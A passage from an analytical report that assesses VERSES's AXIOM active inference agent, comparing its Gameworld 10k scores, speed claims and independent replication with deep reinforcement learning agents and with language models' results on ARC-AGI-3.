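ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of such games. The agent sees a grid of colored squares and a list of permitted actions, and must discover the rules and the goal by playing. Its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people who are new to the game. According to Chollet (2026), the creator of the ARC benchmarks, the games require no language or outside knowledge beyond basic assumptions like those VERSES called core priors. The benchmark therefore tested much of what VERSES said its agents would do well.

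In a June 2025 press release, VERSES (2025) quoted Chollet as saying that agents which act to reduce uncertainty were "badly missing from the deep-learning era". In February 2026, VERSES (2026) told investors that it would apply AXIOM to ARC-AGI-3 to show how widely the technology could be used. It does not appear to have published a score on the benchmark. VERSES did not mention ARC-AGI-3 in its March newsletter, which made commercialization the priority, nor did Hendrickson mention it in the May webinar.

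When the benchmark came out on 25 March 2026, people could solve all the games and the leading AI models scored 0.26 percent, according to ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026). By July the best verified model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had reached 7.78 percent. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent in one set-up and 99.9 percent in another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

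The set-ups differ in what the model can remember. With the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the game, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The second set-up used an adapter for OpenAI's memory features, which preserved Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and compressed long conversations. Astra scored at least 96.7 percent at every level of reasoning effort with the adapter, compared with 17.5 to 62.7 percent with the standard harness. In games Astra solved with both set-ups, the adapter also cut the text Astra processed by 49 percent, which partly addresses VERSES's complaint about the cost of resending old reasoning.

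These results are strong evidence against VERSES's claim about adaptation. In May, Hendrickson said that mainstream systems often need retraining before they can handle a genuinely new situation, and that the industry was hitting a "scaling wall". Four months later, a language model learned unfamiliar games as it played. With the adapter and at maximum effort, it needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels.

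Astra did, however, use an explicit model of the world, which VERSES had long recommended. Its notes recorded objects, positions and rules in a compact code. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had already had success with similar software that made language models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happened, and use it to plan. This raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.33 to 95.35 percent, although Zeng and colleagues replayed low-scoring games at a higher effort setting and kept the better result. In both cases the language model wrote the structure itself, so nobody had to build it in for each game.

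The evidence better supports VERSES's other two criticisms. Astra's notes were readable, but its best scores depended on reasoning that ARC Prize could not see. Astra used actions efficiently, but its 99.9 percent result cost about $19,000 to run. ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per game, and estimated that electricity equal to the energy their brains used would cost less than a tenth of a cent.

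The games also have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world, and a system can score highly on them and still be unreliable. A system that gets each step of a task right 98 percent of the time will complete ten steps without a mistake only about 82 percent of the time, if its errors are independent. If language models make errors that often in longer work, VERSES's complaint that they can fail unpredictably still has merit. But an active inference agent with the same error rate would do no better, unless it could use estimates of its own uncertainty to tell when to stop and check.

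## How does AXIOM work, and what did its tests show?

AXIOM learns an arcade game by dividing the screen into objects, working out how each kind of object moves, and recording what happens when objects meet. It uses this model to predict the results of possible actions. In VERSES's tests, it scored far higher than two deep reinforcement learning agents on four of ten simple games and lower than both on two others. Its advantage seems to have come mainly from a model of objects that suited these games. Information gain, the part of the design most specific to active inference, added little.

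### From pixels to a prediction

*AXIOM* (Heins, Van de Maele and colleagues, 2025) describes four linked mixture models. A mixture model treats data as coming from several groups, each with its own typical values, and matches each new item to the groups that fit it best. For example, the data could be a frame from Explode, a game in which the player moves a bucket to catch falling bombs.

The slot mixture model groups pixels into objects. Each frame has 33,600 pixels, and AXIOM represents each pixel by its color and position. It models an object as a blob with a center, a width, a height and a color, and assigns each pixel to the blob that best explains it. AXIOM also tracks the object's velocity and how long it has been out of sight, for a total of ten numbers per object.

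The identity mixture model sorts objects into types by color and shape. In Explode, it found three types: the bucket, the bombs and the bomber that drops them. AXIOM therefore applies what it learns from one bomb to the next.

The transition mixture model is a library of rules for motion. Each rule is linear:

next state = D × current state + b

The state is the object's list of numbers, D is a table of multipliers and b is a list of constants. A rule for falling might add the bomb's velocity to its position and a fixed amount to its speed. If a bomb is 50 pixels above the ground, falls 4 pixels per step and gains 1 pixel per step in speed, the rule predicts a height of 46 and a speed of 5. One linear rule can't describe a ball that flies straight and then bounces, but AXIOM can switch between rules in a library that all objects share.

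The recurrent mixture model predicts which motion rule an object will follow next. It groups snapshots of objects. Each snapshot records the object's position, velocity and type, the nearest object, the player's action, the reward and the motion rule that applied. In a new situation, AXIOM finds the groups that resemble it and looks up the reward and motion rule that usually go with them. If a bomb is just above the bucket, the closest groups predict a point. AXIOM considers only the nearest object within a set radius, which works when objects interact in pairs.

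### Adding and merging groups

All four models grow in the same way. AXIOM calculates how well each existing group explains a new observation. If no score reaches a threshold, it creates a new group around the observation. Otherwise it updates the group that fits best, except that motion rules stay fixed once created. It processes each frame once, without backpropagation or a store of old frames to relearn from.

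Growth alone produces too many narrow groups. Suppose AXIOM has missed one bomb on the left of the screen and one on the right. It has two groups that predict a penalty, but neither covers a bomb missed in the middle. To merge such groups, AXIOM applies Bayesian model reduction to the recurrent mixture model every 500 frames. It samples up to 2,000 groups, looks for similar pairs, and merges a pair if the simpler model predicts rewards and motion rules at least as well in situations generated from AXIOM's own model. In the example, the merged group also covers the middle, so AXIOM predicts a penalty for missing a bomb anywhere.

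AXIOM merges two groups by adding their counts and subtracting one prior count, so that it doesn't count the prior twice. For example, if two groups each start with a prior count of 1 and then record 3 and 5 events, their counts are 4 and 6, and the merged count is 4 + 6 − 1 = 9.

### Scoring plans

Before each move, AXIOM uses its model to simulate 512 sequences of 32 actions, three times each. Some sequences resemble plans that scored well before, and others are random. It scores each sequence by adding the predicted reward to one tenth of the expected information gain, with later steps counting slightly less. AXIOM carries out the first action of the highest-scoring sequence, then plans again.

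This is a form of expected free energy in which the game's reward takes the place of the agent's preferences. The paper's printed formula appears to have a sign error:

G = −(expected utility − information gain)

Because the agent picks the plan with the lowest G, this formula would make it avoid informative actions. The appendix repeats the formula but also gives a planning procedure that adds information gain to reward. The agent's behavior fits the procedure, since it ran into unfamiliar obstacles more often when information gain was switched on.

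### The scores

VERSES created the benchmark, Gameworld 10k, with help from a large language model. Its ten games resemble classics such as Pong, Breakout and Flappy Bird. An agent gains a point for a success and loses one for a failure. Each agent had 10,000 steps per game, about 12 minutes of human play, and Heins and colleagues ran every test with ten random seeds.

The researchers compared AXIOM with two agents that use neural networks. DreamerV3, from Google DeepMind, learns a model of its surroundings and uses it to imagine future scenarios, according to Scientific American. BBF, short for "Bigger, Better, Faster", learns which actions lead to reward without building a model for planning. The table shows the average total reward and the standard deviation across seeds, along with results for AXIOM without information gain and without model reduction.

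| Game | AXIOM | BBF | DreamerV3 | AXIOM, no information gain | AXIOM, no model reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate | −90 ± 19 | −90 ± 5 | −114 ± 20 | −71 ± 16 | −87 ± 12 |
| Bounce | 27 ± 13 | −1 ± 15 | 14 ± 16 | 8 ± 19 | 8 ± 3 |
| Cross | −68 ± 36 | −48 ± 7 | −27 ± 8 | −7 ± 3 | −34 ± 25 |
| Drive | −49 ± 4 | −37 ± 6 | −45 ± 6 | −32 ± 2 | −67 ± 3 |
| Explode | 180 ± 30 | 101 ± 13 | 35 ± 59 | 190 ± 16 | 165 ± 14 |
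| Fruits | 182 ± 21 | 86 ± 15 | 60 ± 7 | 200 ± 20 | 141 ± 19 |
| Gold | 190 ± 18 | −26 ± 12 | −21 ± 10 | 207 ± 17 | 45 ± 15 |
| Hunt | 206 ± 20 | 4 ± 12 | 6 ± 9 | 216 ± 11 | 48 ± 13 |
| Impact | 189 ± 45 | 122 ± 20 | 168 ± 83 | 181 ± 72 | 197 ± 21 |
| Jump | −55 ± 9 | −96 ± 17 | −55 ± 17 | −43 ± 26 | −45 ± 5 |

AXIOM's average scores on the ten games add up to 712 points, compared with 21 for DreamerV3 and 15 for BBF. Most of that gap comes from Explode, Fruits, Gold and Hunt, where AXIOM's lead is far too large to be due to chance. AXIOM tied with BBF on Aviate and with DreamerV3 on Jump, and its leads over DreamerV3 on Bounce and Impact are small compared with the spread in scores.

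Heins and colleagues write that AXIOM's average was "higher, or on par" in every game, but in their table it averaged less than DreamerV3 on Cross and less than BBF on Drive. With ten runs each, chance is unlikely to explain either gap.

The researchers also gave the neural networks 100,000 steps on two games. On Hunt, BBF eventually matched what AXIOM had reached in 10,000 steps, while DreamerV3 made no measurable progress. On Gold, both improved but stayed below AXIOM.

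### What produced the gains?

Removing information gain raised AXIOM's average score in eight of the ten games, and its total from 712 to 849. The increases on Explode, Fruits, Gold and Hunt are within the spread, so information gain probably made little difference there. Information gain clearly lowered the score on Drive and Cross. Collisions are informative at first, so an agent that seeks information repeats them even though they lose it points.

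In Cross, the player has to cross a busy road. The agent without information gain got the best score in the Cross row, −7, by learning to stay out of the road after the first few collisions instead of trying to cross. Information gain seems to have helped substantially only in Bounce.

Heins and colleagues expect information gain to matter more where rewards are hard to find. That is plausible, and they designed Gameworld so that success would not depend on difficult exploration, which left little chance for curiosity to help. But this means the results can't support VERSES's broader claim that curiosity makes its agents efficient. Without information gain, AXIOM plans for the highest predicted reward, as model-based reinforcement learning does, but with Bayesian mixtures instead of a neural network.

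Model reduction mattered more. Without it, the total fell to 371, and the scores on Gold and Hunt fell by about three quarters. In those two games the player moves freely in two dimensions, so the agent has to apply what it learned in one place to others. Model reduction hurt performance on Cross, where it merged all the safe positions into one familiar group. Hitting a new car then had a higher expected information gain than reaching the far side.

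Without model reduction, AXIOM kept about half of its lead over the neural networks. The rest of the design must account for that half, but no test removed only the assumptions about objects. Such assumptions seem to help, since AXIOM's average rose in nine of the ten games when the researchers set the distance at which objects interact to suit each game.

### Was it 39 times faster?

VERSES (2025) announced that AXIOM learned "39 times faster" than DreamerV3, in about 10 minutes of computing time instead of 370. *Mastering Gameworld 10k in Minutes with the AXIOM 'Digital Brain'* gives the calculation. VERSES scored play from 0 (random) to 1 (optimal) and defined competence as about 0.5. AXIOM needed an average of 3,175 steps to reach competence, and DreamerV3 needed 24,207.

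VERSES's figure of ten minutes for 3,175 steps works out to about 0.18 seconds per step. The paper's timing table lists 0.27 to 0.55 seconds per step for AXIOM, depending on how many plans it considers, and the main tests used the largest number of plans. At those rates, 3,175 steps take 14 to 29 minutes. DreamerV3, at 1.04 seconds per step, would need about seven hours for its 24,207 steps. AXIOM was therefore about 14 times faster overall with the settings that produced its main scores, and 29 times faster with the fewest plans. The paper is inconsistent, however. According to its appendix, AXIOM completed 10,000 steps in about half an hour, which fits VERSES's figure.

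BBF, the tougher comparison, took 0.135 seconds per step, about a quarter of AXIOM's time with the main settings. By VERSES's count, BBF needed 16,638 steps, or 37 minutes, to become competent. AXIOM took 29 minutes, so it was only about 1.3 times faster.

The claim about size is better supported. AXIOM's models had 0.3 to 1.6 million parameters, compared with 6.5 million for BBF and 420 million for DreamerV3.

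### The outside check

VERSES submitted the paper and code to Soothsayer Analytics, a data science consultancy. In *Verses’ AXIOM*, Deshpande, Chauhan and Agrawal (2025) ran AXIOM and DreamerV3 on all ten games with ten seeds each and got scores close to the published ones, which is good evidence that the code does what the paper reports. In their runs, too, DreamerV3 scored slightly higher on Impact. AXIOM averaged 0.47 seconds per step, less than half of DreamerV3's 1.03. They did not test BBF.

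Their count of the steps needed to reach competence doesn't support the advertised advantage. Using what they describe as VERSES's definition, they found that AXIOM needed an average of 2,063 steps across the ten games and DreamerV3 needed 2,067. The near tie is weak evidence of skill because the threshold was an average reward of −0.0034 per step, equivalent to losing 34 points over a whole run, so an agent that never scored or lost a point would pass. DreamerV3 passed on Gold after 184 steps, although it finished with a negative total. DreamerV3's average also leaves out two runs on Jump that never passed.

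Deshpande and colleagues also used a stricter level, the average reward over the last 1,000 steps of each game. AXIOM reached it after 2,902 steps on average. DreamerV3 reached it in only four of ten runs on Fruits, three on Gold and four on Hunt. The three successful Gold runs took an average of 27 steps, probably because of a lucky early coin. On Cross, DreamerV3 reached the level in less than half as many steps as AXIOM. AXIOM learned some games much faster than DreamerV3, but no single multiplier applies to all ten.

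Ten days after its first announcement, VERSES (2025) nevertheless said that Soothsayer had validated the figure of 39. Soothsayer's independence is also uncertain. Its report lists Varun Agrawal as a research assistant at VERSES, but VERSES's press release places him at Soothsayer. One of these affiliations may be a mistake.

VERSES said it had submitted the paper to a leading machine learning conference, but it lists no venue for the paper, although it does for several others. The company released the code, so other researchers can repeat the tests. Chollet told *WIRED* that the work struck him as "very original" and that its goals matched problems he considered important. He did not assess the test scores in the quoted remarks.

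### Can people read it, and does it adapt?

AXIOM is easier to inspect than a neural network. Researchers can draw its groups on the screen and see details such as a patch at the bottom where it predicts a penalty for missing the ball. They can also edit the model. In one test, they changed the colors of all the objects halfway through a game and set AXIOM to identify objects by shape alone. This prevented a drop in performance on Explode but did not help on Hunt, where rewards and obstacles have the same shape.

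Heins and colleagues did not test whether the display helps people predict the agent's moves or find its mistakes. Doing either could be hard, since the recurrent mixture model can hold up to 5,000 groups and each move depends on hundreds of simulated futures.

The evidence that AXIOM adapts to change is weaker. At step 5,000, the researchers changed either the colors or the shapes of the objects. AXIOM coped well with new shapes. With new colors, its performance often dropped and then recovered, because it treated the recolored objects as new types. DreamerV3 behaved much the same way, and neither change appeared to affect BBF. Heins and colleagues suggest that BBF had not yet learned enough for the changes to hurt its performance. That may be right, but the test still shows no advantage for AXIOM.

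These changes also did not alter the rules of the games. VERSES wrote that Gameworld lets researchers halve gravity or swap rewards and penalties in the middle of a game. That would be a much better test of whether an agent can revise its beliefs, but the paper reports no such experiment.

### A benchmark that fits the agent

AXIOM's core priors are that the world consists of objects, and that these objects move continuously unless something hits them, affect each other only when close, and keep their color and shape. VERSES built Gameworld to match these priors. Its objects each have a single color and move in straight segments, at most one interaction happens per frame, and rewards arrive immediately.

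In VERSES's blog post *AXIOM*, the researchers say the agent's success "stems precisely from this alignment". They had a reasonable motive for designing their own games, since Atari games contain quirks, such as delayed penalties, that obscure what an agent has learned about objects. Gameworld is a fair test of whether the right assumptions speed up learning, and they did in several games, but it can't show how AXIOM would do when its assumptions are wrong. The agent also learned each game from scratch, so the scores don't measure whether it can carry knowledge from one game to another, as VERSES's publicity suggested it could.

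Heins and colleagues acknowledge that they engineered the core priors by hand. They want future systems to discover such priors from data, and they name Atari and Minecraft as the next targets.

### Attempts at harder problems

VERSES had already reported Atari results for an earlier agent. *Mastering Atari Games with Natural Intelligence* compared that agent with IRIS, which uses the same kind of neural network as language models, after each had trained for 10,000 steps. In sample games, VERSES's agent won at Pong by 20 to 6 and at Boxing by 83 to 63, and it crossed the road 17 times in Freeway, where IRIS never succeeded. But these were selected games, and the Pong chart showed the highest scores attained, not averages. VERSES called the results preliminary and promised a full paper with more games. The later AXIOM paper used Gameworld and left Atari for future work.

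The renormalized generative models in *From pixels to planning* (2024), by Friston, Heins and colleagues, were meant to make active inference work at larger scales. According to *Renormalising Generative Models for Active Inference* (2026), a guide to rebuilding the method, the central step is to group neighboring patterns, such as patches of an image, and represent each recurring combination as a single state one level up. The model also groups patterns over time, so that a sequence of small changes becomes one event. Repeating this produces a hierarchy whose top level can plan in large steps. The idea of adding structure when new data require it came to AXIOM from these models, but AXIOM replaced their purely discrete states with continuous ones and added the assumptions about objects.

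The robotics work came closest to a practical task. Pezzato, Çatal and colleagues (2025), in *Mobile Manipulation with Active Inference for Long-Horizon Rearrangement Tasks*, used one active inference model to choose among skills and another to control the robot's whole body. On Habitat, a benchmark that simulates homes, their system outperformed leading methods on all three long rearrangement tasks, could recover from failed steps, and needed no training beforehand. Because VERSES did not design the benchmark, this is better evidence than Gameworld that active inference can handle complex tasks. But the system was built for robots, so its results don't show that AXIOM could learn such tasks by itself.
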